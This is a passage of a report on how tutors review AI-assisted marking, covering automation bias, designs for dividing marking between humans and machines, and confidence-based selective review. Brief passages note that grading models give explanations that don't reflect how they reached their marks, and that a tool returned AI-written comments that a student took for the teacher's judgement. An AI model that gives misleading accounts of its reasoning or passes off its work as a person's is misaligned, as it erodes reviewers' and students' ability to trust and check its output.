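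The paper calls the mediation results suggestive. It also recommends that grading tools signal competence, which is odd advice if teachers left harsh marks in place because they saw the tool as competent.

### Whether essays would make deference stronger

An essay has no list of correct parts. If a program gives the charging-drivers essay a 1 and the tutor is inclined to give a 2, the tutor could defend either mark, so accepting the 1 wouldn't count as automation bias in the strict sense. This suggests that a program's mark has more influence on subjective work, at least when the mark is defensible.

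The larger effect among Greek humanities teachers seems to support this, but they had the same kind of five-part list as everyone else. Only the teachers and their subjects differed, so the result doesn't show what happens when the correct mark is unclear.

Tutors may defer less to a machine mark when they judge an argument than when they count points, because they may trust themselves more. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (2026), Keulemans, Meller and colleagues had seven teaching assistants at KU Leuven in Belgium try a prototype that marks essays with GPT-4o and explains each mark. Three were positive about using it for formal matters such as language and referencing style, but thought that content needed human judgement. One said of the formal matters, "You can almost blindly accept it". The three kept this view even after learning that the AI's marks agreed less well with human marks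 on language than on content, so they would have checked the software least closely where it was less reliable.

Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity could make tutors either more or less likely to correct a machine mark. It might well do both, with tutors letting a mark stand when it differs slightly from their own view and resisting it when it differs a lot, but testing this needs an experiment with real essays and independent marks.

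Whether reviewers correct wrong machine marks matters most for strong students. This is because mark compression gives them harsh machine marks, which Greek teachers were more reluctant to correct.

### Experiments with an unaided comparison

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, made the comparison that the Greek study lacks. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to judge whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective. Everyone made 20 judgements in each of five conditions, one of them without AI. In the other four, participants saw GPT-4's verdict alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The verdict was right on 16 of the 20 judgements in each of these conditions.

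| What participants saw | Tutors' errors when the AI was wrong | Tutors' errors when the AI was right | Others' errors when the AI was wrong | Others' errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 21% | 76% | 13% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 80% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 20% | 79% | 10% |

The unaided condition in the first row is needed to measure the effect of a wrong AI verdict. Tutors got 66% of the items wrong when they saw one, but they got 52% of those items wrong by themselves, so the verdict added 14 percentage points. For the other participants, it added about 22.

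Tutors were less easily misled by the AI than the others, but they also ignored more of its correct verdicts, and their overall accuracy was lower. With both kinds of explanation, tutors were right 73% of the time and the others 77%. Anyone who had copied the AI would have been right 80% of the time. The comparison is weak evidence about expertise, because the tutors, whose average age was 22, were no better than the others at the task without AI. The task was also a yes-or-no decision about praise, which is very different from marking an essay.

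*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes a test in which ten trainee teachers and five experienced teachers marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The teachers then saw an AI system's scores, confidence ratings and explanations, and could revise their marks. The trainees' average agreement with the reference marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' average rose from 0.71 to 0.77, a change that was not statistically significant. The system alone reached 0.73.

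The experienced teachers with AI therefore did slightly better than the AI alone, but the trainees with AI did worse than the AI alone. The paper doesn't report separate results for essays the AI scored wrongly, so it can't show whether a wrong score misled anyone. The study also had no group that looked at the essays a second time without AI, and a second look might have helped by itself.

### Pathologists before and after advice

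Some medical experiments record an expert's judgement before and after advice, so researchers can count the correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

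For one part of the analysis, an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Switching corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Yet the average error over all images fell from 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Advice can make estimates more accurate on average but still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents at a threshold, and the same could happen at a grade boundary.

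The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 estimates, including the many on which the AI was right. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because people also change their minds without advice, as the Californian readers did when they rescored essays. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how many.

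In their final estimates, the experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. Under the countdown, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but time pressure raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

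These weights probably overstate the anchoring. An accurate AI's prediction and a fresh look at the image both tend to be near the truth, so a second estimate would often move toward the AI's figure even if the expert hadn't seen it. Participants also always did the assisted round second, when they had more practice.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that seeing an AI's predictions did not, on average, improve radiologists' assessments of chest X-rays, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The study had 227 professional radiologists assess X-rays with and without the predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, and compared their assessments with the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing the clinical history did improve their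 assessments on average. In marking, the nearest equivalent to that history is what a tutor knows about the course, such as which arguments came up in the seminar.

The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction, but less than its accuracy warranted, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Neglect alone would only make the advice less useful. The advice became harmful because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

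A tutor can make the same mistake. Suppose a tutor's reading of an essay puts the odds of a First at three to one, or 75%, and the program's mark is just as informative. If the two judgments are independent, together they raise the odds to nine to one, or 90%. But if both rest on the same elegant sentences, the program's mark adds nothing and the probability stays at 75%. A tutor who likes that style could easily take the program's agreement as confirmation when it reflects the same bias.

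High-confidence AI predictions improved the radiologists' assessments, but uncertain ones made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly.

### Why deference and neglect can both occur

The same reviewer can defer too much to a wrong machine mark and give too little weight to a correct one. Suppose a tutor always moves 30% of the way from their own mark towards the program's, and two essays both deserve 8 out of 10. On the first, the tutor would have given 8 and the program gives 5, so the tutor lowers a correct mark to 7.1. On the second, the tutor would have given 5 and the program gives 8, so the tutor raises the mark only to 5.9.

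Telling this tutor to trust the software less would improve the first mark but worsen the second. The tutor needs a way to tell which essay the software marked wrongly. Chen and colleagues' results fit this account, since tutors followed some wrong verdicts and rejected some correct ones in the same session.

An experiment's design also affects which fault it can find. The proposed mark in the Greek study was always wrong, so any reliance on it counted as an error, and the study could not detect neglect of correct marks. The radiologists' AI was better than most of them, so ignoring it could make their results much worse. To find out which problem its own tutors have, a department would need to include both correct and incorrect marks in the same test.

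### Explanations and training as remedies

Chen and colleagues found that seeing the AI's written reasons made people more likely to accept its verdict, whether it was right or wrong, so explanations may not help reviewers catch wrong marks. Compared with having no AI, seeing the verdict with reasons prevented about 1.5 errors in every 20 judgements by tutors and caused about 0.9. This small gain depends on the AI being right 80% of the time. If tutors reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once its accuracy fell below about 71%.

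Highlighting the relevant phrases had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong verdicts. Both kinds of explanation slowed tutors down, from about 6 seconds per item with the verdict alone to 10 to 12 seconds. Four of the seven teaching assistants in Leuven complained about how much they had to read. Keulemans and colleagues' prototype requires a tutor to accept or edit the mark for every criterion, but a tutor can accept a mark without checking it.

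Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a larger trial of explanations, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, with about 1,500 schoolteachers. The trial, which is under way or complete, compares marking with no AI, with an AI's suggested grade, and with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence reason. The Greek study had no unaided group. Some of the suggested grades are deliberately wrong, so the trial can measure whether explanations help teachers tell good advice from bad.

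*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes another registered trial, which plans to have 3,000 teachers each mark one real handwritten script. The student's name varies at random. A third of the teachers work without AI, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. The trial should show whether AI widens or narrows any difference in marks between names, and whether a harsh assistant makes teachers mark more harshly. The two trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither appears to have any published results.

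There is less evidence on training. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru. According to the preprint's title, a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek study, told Monash Business School that warning people about AI errors isn't enough and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea. A trial would have to count both the wrong machine marks that trained teachers catch and the correct ones they reject to show that the course works.

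## How can marking be divided between tutor and machine?

The Greek teachers who let harsh marks stand had seen the machine's proposed mark before they could form their own view. A department can instead have tutors mark first, never show them the machine's mark, or leave the marking to the machine while tutors keep control of the rubric.

Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual compares several ways of dividing marking between people and machines in high-stakes exams. It says any process must make clear who is accountable for the final mark and exactly what the "human in the loop" does. Most proposals are versions of five designs.

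### The machine marks and the tutor reviews

When the tutor opens each script, the program has already marked it, usually with reasons and a draft comment, and the tutor can change any of these. Careful review can catch obvious errors, but the tutor will probably leave a score unchanged if it is five marks too low but still defensible.

Williamson sees no efficiency gain in this design if a person reviews every answer, and warns that reviewers may anchor on the machine's mark or accept it uncritically. When the reviewer and the machine disagree, Williamson thinks a second marker should also check the answer, which adds more work. But the design produces a lot of data on the machine's errors, so it may suit a trial better than routine use.

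Checking marks is also a different task from marking, and people may do it less well, especially when most of the marks are right and the process lets them skip the thinking that marking requires. Williamson takes this point from *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025). They study the arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe, so the point applies to tutors only by analogy.

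Direct evidence shows that seeing an earlier mark influences human examiners. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) describes a 1979 study in which senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.74 on the 100 scripts that still showed the original marks and comments, and by 5.51 on the 100 clean scripts.

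But marks can agree more closely without being less accurate. In an Ofqual experiment, 32 examiners re-marked scripts from candidates who had challenged their results. Reviewers who could see the first mark came closer to the script's estimated true score than single examiners who marked it afresh. Ofqual suggests that a fresh marker avoids the first marker's influence but can add new mistakes. Two blind marks, with the examiners agreeing on a final mark where they differed, did best, but beat reviewing with the first mark visible by only about five or six scripts in every hundred.

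A tutor reviewing a machine's mark could benefit in the same way if the program detects things the tutor misses. However, mark compression lowers the machine's marks for nearly every strong script, whereas a single examiner's errors raise some marks and lower others.

Tutors can save time by checking only a sample of the machine's marks. Williamson asks whether a person would have to re-mark everything if a sampled mark turned out to be wrong and nobody could explain why.

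### The tutor marks first and the machine flags disagreements

In one arrangement, the tutor marks each script as usual, without seeing any machine output. A program marks the same scripts and flags any where the two marks are far apart. The tutor or a colleague then reviews the flagged scripts, and only a person can change a mark.

*Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany to use machine marking alongside human graders. In the first, nobody sees the machine's marks for individual students. The software averages the differences between its marks and a grader's over all the exams that person has graded, and alerts a senior academic if the grader seems unusually harsh or generous. In the second, the software sends the individual questions with the largest differences to another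 person. The paper recommends starting with these two approaches because a machine error can't affect a student's mark unless a person adopts it.

Flagging answers where the tutor's and the program's marks differ is good at finding slips, such as a skipped page or a total entered wrongly. It can't find an error that both make, because their marks then agree.

Whether a flag deserves attention depends on the program. Gobrecht and colleagues trained a model, had it and human tutors re-grade 1,600 exam answers from 16 courses, and compared both sets of marks with the official ones. The median gap was 11% of the available marks for the model and 20% for the tutors. The comparison favours the model because it had learned from the university's official marks, while the tutors had never graded those courses. Still, the result suggests that a large gap can be informative.

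Compression is also a problem when choosing which scripts to review. The models that marked the British psychology assignments gave First-class work about 12 marks less than humans did, on average, so a rule that flags every gap of 10 marks would flag most of the Firsts. The tutor would then spend extra time rechecking marks that were probably right. A better rule would flag a script only when the machine's mark is unusual compared with those it gives other scripts the tutor has marked at that level.

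### Both mark independently and a third judgement settles large gaps

In parallel marking, the tutor and the program mark independently, and if their marks differ widely, another person decides the mark. Williamson says that this avoids anchoring and gives exam boards a useful way to monitor their markers. Unlike in flagging, the first tutor doesn't have to defend or abandon a mark already given, because the disagreement is settled by someone who hasn't seen the script before.

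The adjudicator can still anchor on the two marks, so it helps to read the script before seeing them. Williamson adds that the adjudicator must be confident in weighing a human mark against a machine's, since humans and machines make different kinds of errors. Someone also has to monitor which students' scripts go to adjudication. If a program marks second-language writers harshly, more of their scripts will show large gaps between the two marks and go to a second decision that could lower the mark.

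A department has to decide how large a gap between the tutor's mark and the machine's should count as a disagreement. In Vidal Rodeiro's *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, a script went to the principal examiner when two human marks differed by more than 10% of the mark range. In Classical Greek, 16 scripts exceeded that limit when second examiners marked without seeing the first mark, and none did when they could see it. A department that lets its tutors see the machine's mark may therefore find very few disagreements and wrongly conclude that the program is accurate.

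The rule for small gaps affects many more students than the rule for large ones. One option is to average the two marks. If the tutor gives 74 and the program gives 66, the student gets 70, a mark that nobody decided on. Averaging also carries over half of any compression in the program's marks. Another option is to combine the two marks using a formula. If a person is supposed to decide every mark, the tutor's mark has to stand whenever the gap is too small for adjudication.

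### The tutor marks and the machine drafts comments

The tutor can also decide the mark alone and use the program only for feedback. In Gobrecht and colleagues' version, the tutor enters a score, say 5 out of 10, and the program drafts an explanation of what the student got right and what was missing. The tutor can use, edit or discard this draft.

The program drafts its explanation after the tutor has chosen the mark, so the draft can't influence that choice, but it also does little to test it. A program that has to explain a 5 will produce reasons for a 5, and it would probably have done the same for an 8 if the tutor had typed that by mistake. A tutor who checks the draft against the script may notice that the reasons don't fit, but a fluent justification could just as easily make a wrong mark look correct.

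Separating grading from feedback makes sense for another reason. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an LLM with teaching assistants in one undergraduate mathematics course. The LLM applied the rubric more strictly: it required explicit reasoning for steps that the course let students leave out, and it took marks off for solutions that differed from the instructor's. The study concludes that a single system is unlikely to suit both grading and feedback. For example, telling a student that a step could have been justified may be helpful even when the proof deserves full marks.

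AI-written comments need a tutor's review as much as marks do. Steven Swanson, an American engineering teacher, built a grading tool that could return AI-written grades and comments to students automatically. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a student who thanked Swanson for an encouraging comment that had prompted him to redo an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. It was accurate, but the student wrongly believed that his teacher had judged his work, and Swanson removed the feature.

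### People refine the rubric and the machine applies it

Sapkota and Murshed describe how human markers calibrate on sample answers, revise the rubric when unexpected answers turn up, compare borderline cases and audit the final scores. A simple LLM grader does none of this and applies the rubric to each script in isolation. In the fifth design, the tutor concentrates on the rubric and the program applies it.

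One tutor would give a 2, and another a 1, to the student who argues for charging drivers and deals with the objection in half a sentence. In this design, the program might prompt the tutor to decide whether naming an objection and answering it briefly counts as weighing it. If the tutor decides that it doesn't, that decision becomes a written rule, which the program applies to every script.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, built a system of this kind called GradeHITL. It works in a cycle:

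1. An LLM grades answers that experts have already marked, and the system collects the ones it got wrong.
2. The LLM writes questions about the rubric. The system gives priority to those that arose from marks it was least confident about.
3. A grading expert answers some of the questions. In the experiment, another LLM answered the rest to limit the expert's workload.
4. The system keeps only the questions and answers that lead to correct marks on a separate set of answers.
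5. The LLM uses these to work out why it made its mistakes, and adds new rules to the rubric. It leaves the experts' original wording alone.

GradeHITL was tested with GPT-4o on 1,376 answers to six questions about teaching mathematics, each marked on a three-point scale. With the original rubric, the average QWK over the six questions works out at 0.56. An earlier system, which automatically revised the rubric based on its errors on marked answers, reached 0.74, and GradeHITL reached 0.77.

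Most of the improvement therefore came from the marked examples, and the questions and answers added little. Average accuracy rose from about 80% to 82%, or roughly one more correct mark per question, because each test set had only about 46 answers. On one question, QWK was slightly lower than with the automatic system.

The method also needs many human-marked answers. Each rubric was refined on about 180 of them, so a tutor with 100 scripts would run out before the refinement was finished. The method makes more sense for a question that is reused every year.

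*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) proposes a less labour-intensive way to grade exams held as conversations with an AI. The instructor scores 20 difficult exchanges, then marks "Agree" or "Disagree" on the AI's assessments. The software allows mass grading only if the instructor disagrees at most once, and the instructor can override any score afterwards. This check is weak because the instructor sees the AI's assessment before agreeing with it, and because the sample is small. With one disagreement in 20 answers, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

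Refining a rubric can correct a misunderstanding across a whole class at once, which is hard to do by reviewing scripts one by one. But a rubric can't anticipate every good answer, so a tutor who reads only the rubric and a sample of scripts will miss the student with a sound argument that no rule covers. A mistaken rule will also affect the whole class.

### What does the shorter time leave out?

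Suppose a tutor has 100 scripts and takes 12 minutes to mark each one. That is a realistic pace for exam scripts, since Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six an hour. The other figures in this table are assumptions for illustration, and they leave out the time it takes to set up the software.

| Design | Human work on 100 scripts | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor marks alone | 100 at 12 minutes | 20 h |
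| Machine marks, tutor reviews | 100 at 4 minutes | 6 h 40 min |
| Tutor marks, machine flags | 100 at 12 minutes, then 20 again at 5 | 21 h 40 min |
| Both mark, third judgement | 100 at 12 minutes, then 20 at 12 by a colleague | 24 h |
| Tutor marks, machine drafts comments | 100 at 10 minutes | 16 h 40 min |
| People refine the rubric | 20 at 12 minutes, 1 hour on the rubric, 80 reviewed at 4 minutes | 10 h 20 min |

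The two designs that keep the tutor's independent mark on every script and add a second opinion take longer than marking alone. Reviewing machine marks saves 13 hours and 20 minutes. Some of that saving could be harmless, because a tutor who no longer has to write comments or add up marks might save three or four minutes a script without thinking any less about the work.

At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read, so a tutor who marks one in four minutes hasn't read all of it at a normal pace. Four minutes might be plenty for short answers.

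According to Williamson's summary of research on how examiners think, some questions only require an examiner to match an answer to the mark scheme or scan the page for a required point, while others require the examiner to evaluate the whole response, considering its meaning, structure, accuracy and logic. A quick review of the program's grading reduces the second kind of work to the first. The tutor reads the program's statement that the essay "does not weigh an objection", scans for an objection, and moves on. The tutor is much less likely to notice a strength that the program didn't mention, or to ask how the essay compares with the one before.

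Some of the examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's study expected to work faster when they could see an earlier examiner's marks and comments, but their pace was about the same. Their instructions were to mark the scripts fully, so the result doesn't show how long a lighter check would take. It does suggest that seeing someone else's mark doesn't speed up the judgement itself. A tutor who gets through essays three times as fast when a machine has marked them first is therefore probably doing less judging.

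### AI judges beside teachers

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts and decides which is better, before any marks are given. A statistical model combines many such decisions into a scale, and a script that beats strong scripts ends up near the top. No More Marking, a British company, has run this kind of assessment with schools for about ten years and added AI judges in 2025. The results below come from the company's reports on its own product.

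No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that LLMs made baffling errors when marking single pieces of writing but did much better at choosing between two. The company recommends that AI judges make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%. In one assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools, the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions. Two human judges agree about 85% of the time, according to *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026). Christodoulou runs No More Marking's education work, and Wheadon runs the company.

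These percentages are not comparable with agreement on marks, because two judges choosing at random between two essays would agree half the time. They also depend on which essays are paired, since almost anyone can tell an excellent essay from a very poor one.

No More Marking reports that only 324 of the disagreements, or 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points on a scale from about 300 to 700. It blames human error for all of the largest disagreements, such as a teacher being put off by untidy handwriting. But the AI made most of the decisions that built the scale, so the size of each gap is largely the AI's own estimate, and the company itself decided whether the teacher or the AI was wrong.

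No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* describes the teacher's share of the marking in one class. Amaryllis Barton, an English teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon, made 26 comparisons of magazine articles by 26 pupils, seeing each article twice. Each comparison took 41.5 seconds on average, including time to record a spoken comment, so she finished in under 20 minutes. She had already read drafts of the articles, which the company acknowledges made her faster.

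She agreed with the AI on 16 of the 26 comparisons (62%), and chance alone would do at least as well about one time in six. The company attributes the low figure to the narrow range of ability in the class, which is plausible, and says she was happy with the scores. But she had little influence on them. At the recommended ten judgements per script, each article would appear in about 20 comparisons, and she made two of them.

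The pupils said that knowing a person had read their work mattered more than they had expected. They could accept the AI's comments only if they knew their teacher agreed.

The claimed savings depend on the estimate used for traditional marking time. The case study estimates four hours for traditional marking of these articles with feedback, or about nine minutes each. Elsewhere on its website, No More Marking assumes two hours for 30 essays, or four minutes each, and says AI judges cut the two hours to six minutes.

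Schools preparing pupils for GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16 in England, usually want marks based on the exam board's mark scheme. The company's answer is Double Marker, which No More Marking's *Double Marker* guide describes as a system with two markers:

1. AI judges compare all the scripts within each school and put them in order.
2. The company takes 20% of each school's scripts and has them judged against one another, which places all the schools on one scale.
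3. Teachers mark a selected sample of answers with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's results.
4. Software adjusts the AI's scale to fit the teachers' marks. Without this step, the best pupil would get 40 out of 40 however good the work was.
5. The system flags answers on which a teacher and the AI differ widely, and a senior marker can override the AI.

Fourteen schools tried it in June and July 2026 on practice exams in English language and literature. Teachers typically marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, and schools had marks and feedback within two weeks of the exam. No More Marking calls the pilot very successful and says heads of department found the marks accurate, but it gives no figures for how closely the adjusted marks matched teachers' marks. It planned a second round with 50 schools for the autumn.

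Double Marker uses parallel marking for a sample and machine marking for the rest. The blind sample is a strength because the teachers' marks are independent and can show whether the AI is too harsh or too generous overall. They are much less useful for correcting an individual pupil's mark. If the AI judges place an essay too low, adjusting the scale won't move it past the essays above it, and the flag can work only if a teacher has marked that essay. An earlier version of the guide claimed a 90% cut in marking workload, which suggests that teachers never mark most answers. That may be acceptable for a practice exam, where the teacher can correct mistakes in class.

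### Choices in the interface

Two tools with the same design on paper can leave the tutor with very different decisions, depending mostly on when the machine's mark appears. A tool can show the mark as soon as the tutor opens the script, or hide it until the tutor has entered their own. Hiding it removes most of the time saving, so a compromise is to hide it on a random tenth of the scripts. In the example of 100 scripts, marking ten in full would raise the review time from 6 hours 40 minutes to 8 hours, and would give the tutor some idea of how far the reviewed marks had drifted.

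A tutor can check a deduction quickly if the tool quotes the sentence behind it. The model's explanation of its grade is less useful. *CHiLLER* (2026), which presents a grading system for short answers, notes that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the grade. The tutor also still needs the original script, because quotations show only what the program detected. Swanson's tool sometimes took points off for work it couldn't read, nearly always because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint.

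Asking the program for evidence may improve the marks themselves. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), an AI gave more points than human examiners in its first round of grading. The second round added notes of the evidence, page-by-page checks, and fields for confidence and review, and the marks were generally lower. The researchers changed several things at once, so the evidence notes may account for only part of the drop.

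Bulk approval can undo this division of marking. If one button accepts 100 marks, the tutor can approve every script without opening any. Swanson replaced automatic return with a dashboard where the teacher can edit, override, reject or return each draft, and argues that review has to mean checking the work against the rubric. The teacher can still go through the drafts in one pass, so the dashboard relies on the teacher to do the checking. A stricter tool could withhold each mark until the tutor has opened the script, but opening a script doesn't prove that the tutor read it.

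A log of changes would show some of this. It should record the machine's mark, the tutor's first mark if there was one, the final mark, who changed it and why. Gobrecht and colleagues point out that a department could then count how often a flag leads to a new mark, which tests whether the flags are worth the time. The log would also show if a tutor had accepted all 100 of the machine's marks at 20 seconds each. It can't show whether those marks were right, so a student who contests one should have the answer marked again by hand, as Swanson's school agreed. Preferably, the new marker can't see the machine's draft.

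## Can software tell which answers need a person?

Reviewing every machine mark takes hours, and a tutor who reads only a random sample will miss most of the errors. In selective review, the software keeps the marks that seem reliable and sends a tutor only the answers whose marks seem doubtful. Nobody reads the rest, so this is safe only if most of the wrong marks are on the answers sent to the tutor.

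### Accepting some marks and sending on the rest

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The program proposes a mark and a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1.
2. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the program accepts the mark as final.
3. If it doesn't, the answer goes to a tutor, who decides the mark.

Coverage is the share of marks the program accepts. A tutor also needs to know the error rate among those marks, because nobody will correct the errors.

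Suppose a program marks 1,000 short answers and gets 100 wrong. It accepts 600 of its marks, of which 18 are wrong, and sends the other 400, of which 82 are wrong, to tutors. Coverage is 60%, and the error rate is 3% among accepted marks, compared with 10% overall. If tutors fix 70% of the 82 wrong marks and add no errors of their own, about 25 remain wrong. Including the 18 that no tutor saw, the total is about 43 wrong marks.

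| Procedure | Answers a tutor reads | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every machine mark | 0 | 100 |
| Review 400 chosen at random | 400 | 72 |
| Review the 400 with the lowest confidence | 400 | 43 |
| Review every answer | 1,000 | 30 |

For the same amount of reading, choosing answers by the software's confidence removes about twice as many errors as choosing them at random. Reviewing every answer would leave fewer errors but take two and a half times the work. The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and the experiments on reviewers who defer to a machine's mark suggest it could be lower. At 40%, about 67 wrong marks would remain. Even perfect reviewers would leave the 18 wrong marks in the answers they don't review.

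Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among accepted marks but gives the tutor more to read. *CHiLLER*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, measures this trade-off on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining at Stockholm University. There were 12 "large errors", meaning machine marks that differed from the teacher's by at least two marks.

| Threshold | Marks accepted | Accepted marks identical to the teacher's | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors sent to the teacher |
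|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 161 | 79% | 19 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 151 | 82% | 29 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 127 | 87% | 53 | 11 |

The first 19 answers sent to the teacher include eight large errors. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 sends the teacher 24 more answers but catches only two more large errors. At 0.50, the threshold the researchers chose before the test, the system accepts three large errors and 24 grades that are off by one mark.

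### Where the confidence value comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence value is to ask the model for one. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), models reported a whole number from 1 to 10 with each yes-or-no decision on whether an answer met a rubric item. This adds almost nothing to the cost of grading, but models tend to pick high numbers, so a threshold halfway up the scale may flag almost no answers for the tutor.

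A second method uses the model's own probabilities. An LLM writes text in small pieces and computes a probability for each possible next piece, so a program can work out the model's probability for each permitted mark. For the essay on charging drivers, these might be 1% for a mark of 0, 90% for a 1 and 9% for a 2. The program would then propose a 1 with a confidence of 0.90. A tutor who pastes essays into an ordinary chatbot doesn't see these probabilities.

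They often don't match how often the model is right. Temperature scaling corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of each probability by a single number, T, and converting the results back into probabilities that add up to 1:

new probability of a mark = (old probability)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all marks)

With T = 2, the three probabilities become about 7%, 70% and 22%, so confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70. With T = 0.5, confidence rises to 0.99. The proposed mark stays at 1 because scaling never changes which mark is most probable.

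To choose T, developers need answers that people have already marked. They group the machine's marks by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its marks that were right. If a group of 100 marks has an average confidence of 0.90 and 80 are right, the gap is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all groups, weighted by group size. Developers pick the T that makes this error smallest.

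*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the Stockholm group, did this for three collections of answers. On the data mining course, the best T was 0.34, which cut the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. On engineering answers, it was 1.82, which cut the error from 0.10 to 0.05. A T below 1 raises confidence and a T above 1 lowers it. The same base model, trained separately on each collection, had therefore been underconfident in data mining and overconfident in engineering, so a department can't use a T fitted to another course.

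The third source of confidence is agreement across repeated runs. The program marks the same answer several times, proposes the most common mark, and uses that mark's share of the runs as its confidence. If 14 of 20 runs give a 1, the confidence is 0.70. The method works with any chatbot, but it multiplies the cost and is useful only if the marks vary. *Automated Grading with AI?* (Mühlhoff and Quägwer, 2026) found considerable differences between marks for identical work in tests of two widely used grading tools.

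All three methods get harder to use on a long scale. On an essay marked out of 100, a model might spread its probability over every mark from 58 to 66, and its confidence in the most likely mark could be only 0.15. It would make more sense to measure the chance that the model's mark is within, say, five marks of the correct one.

### Which source works best

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the three sources of confidence estimates on seven open-weight models and three collections of science answers. The model's own stated confidence had the lowest average calibration error, at 0.17, compared with 0.23 for five repeated runs and 0.24 for the internal probabilities.

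Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, found a different ranking when they tested one open model on school science answers. Repeated runs had the lowest calibration error (0.03), followed by the model's stated confidence (0.05) and its internal probabilities (0.10). The rankings differ probably partly because they first adjusted the values from every source using a batch of human-marked answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the raw values. Adjustment removes much of the disadvantage of a source whose values are simply too high.

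Good calibration lets a tutor predict the error rate at a given confidence threshold, but selective review also needs wrong marks to get lower confidence than right ones. That determines how many errors the tutor catches. If a question has just two possible marks, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but keeps the answers in the same order, so the 400 least confident answers stay the same.

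Software has had modest success at telling which answers need a person. In the best case that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found, a randomly chosen right mark had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even their best-performing runs could accept only about 11% to 20% of the marks while keeping the error rate among accepted marks down to 5%.

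Cong and colleagues improved on this by adding information about the answers. They grouped similar answers that people had already marked and checked whether the marks within each group were consistent. A new answer that resembled a group with mixed marks counted as ambiguous. They trained a small statistical model to combine this measure with the three confidence sources and the length of the answer. When the system marked every answer, 70% of its marks were right. When it passed the 40% it was least confident about to a person, about 90% of its remaining marks were right.

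For 1,000 answers, that would mean accepting 600 marks, about 60 of them wrong, more than three times as many as in the invented example above. The method also needs marked answers, and Cong and colleagues used about 450.

Ambiguity matters in subjective work because it changes the tutor's task. Some answers go to the tutor because the program can't handle them, and a competent tutor will mark them easily. Others go to the tutor because tutors would disagree about them too, and one tutor's mark won't settle that disagreement.

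### What four systems achieved

Developers have reported encouraging figures for selective review, but all four systems below were tested on answers that people had already marked. The researchers calculated what would have happened if a tutor had received the doubtful answers, rather than having tutors handle flagged answers while marking a real exam.

| System | Material | Share accepted | Result |
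|---|---|---|---|
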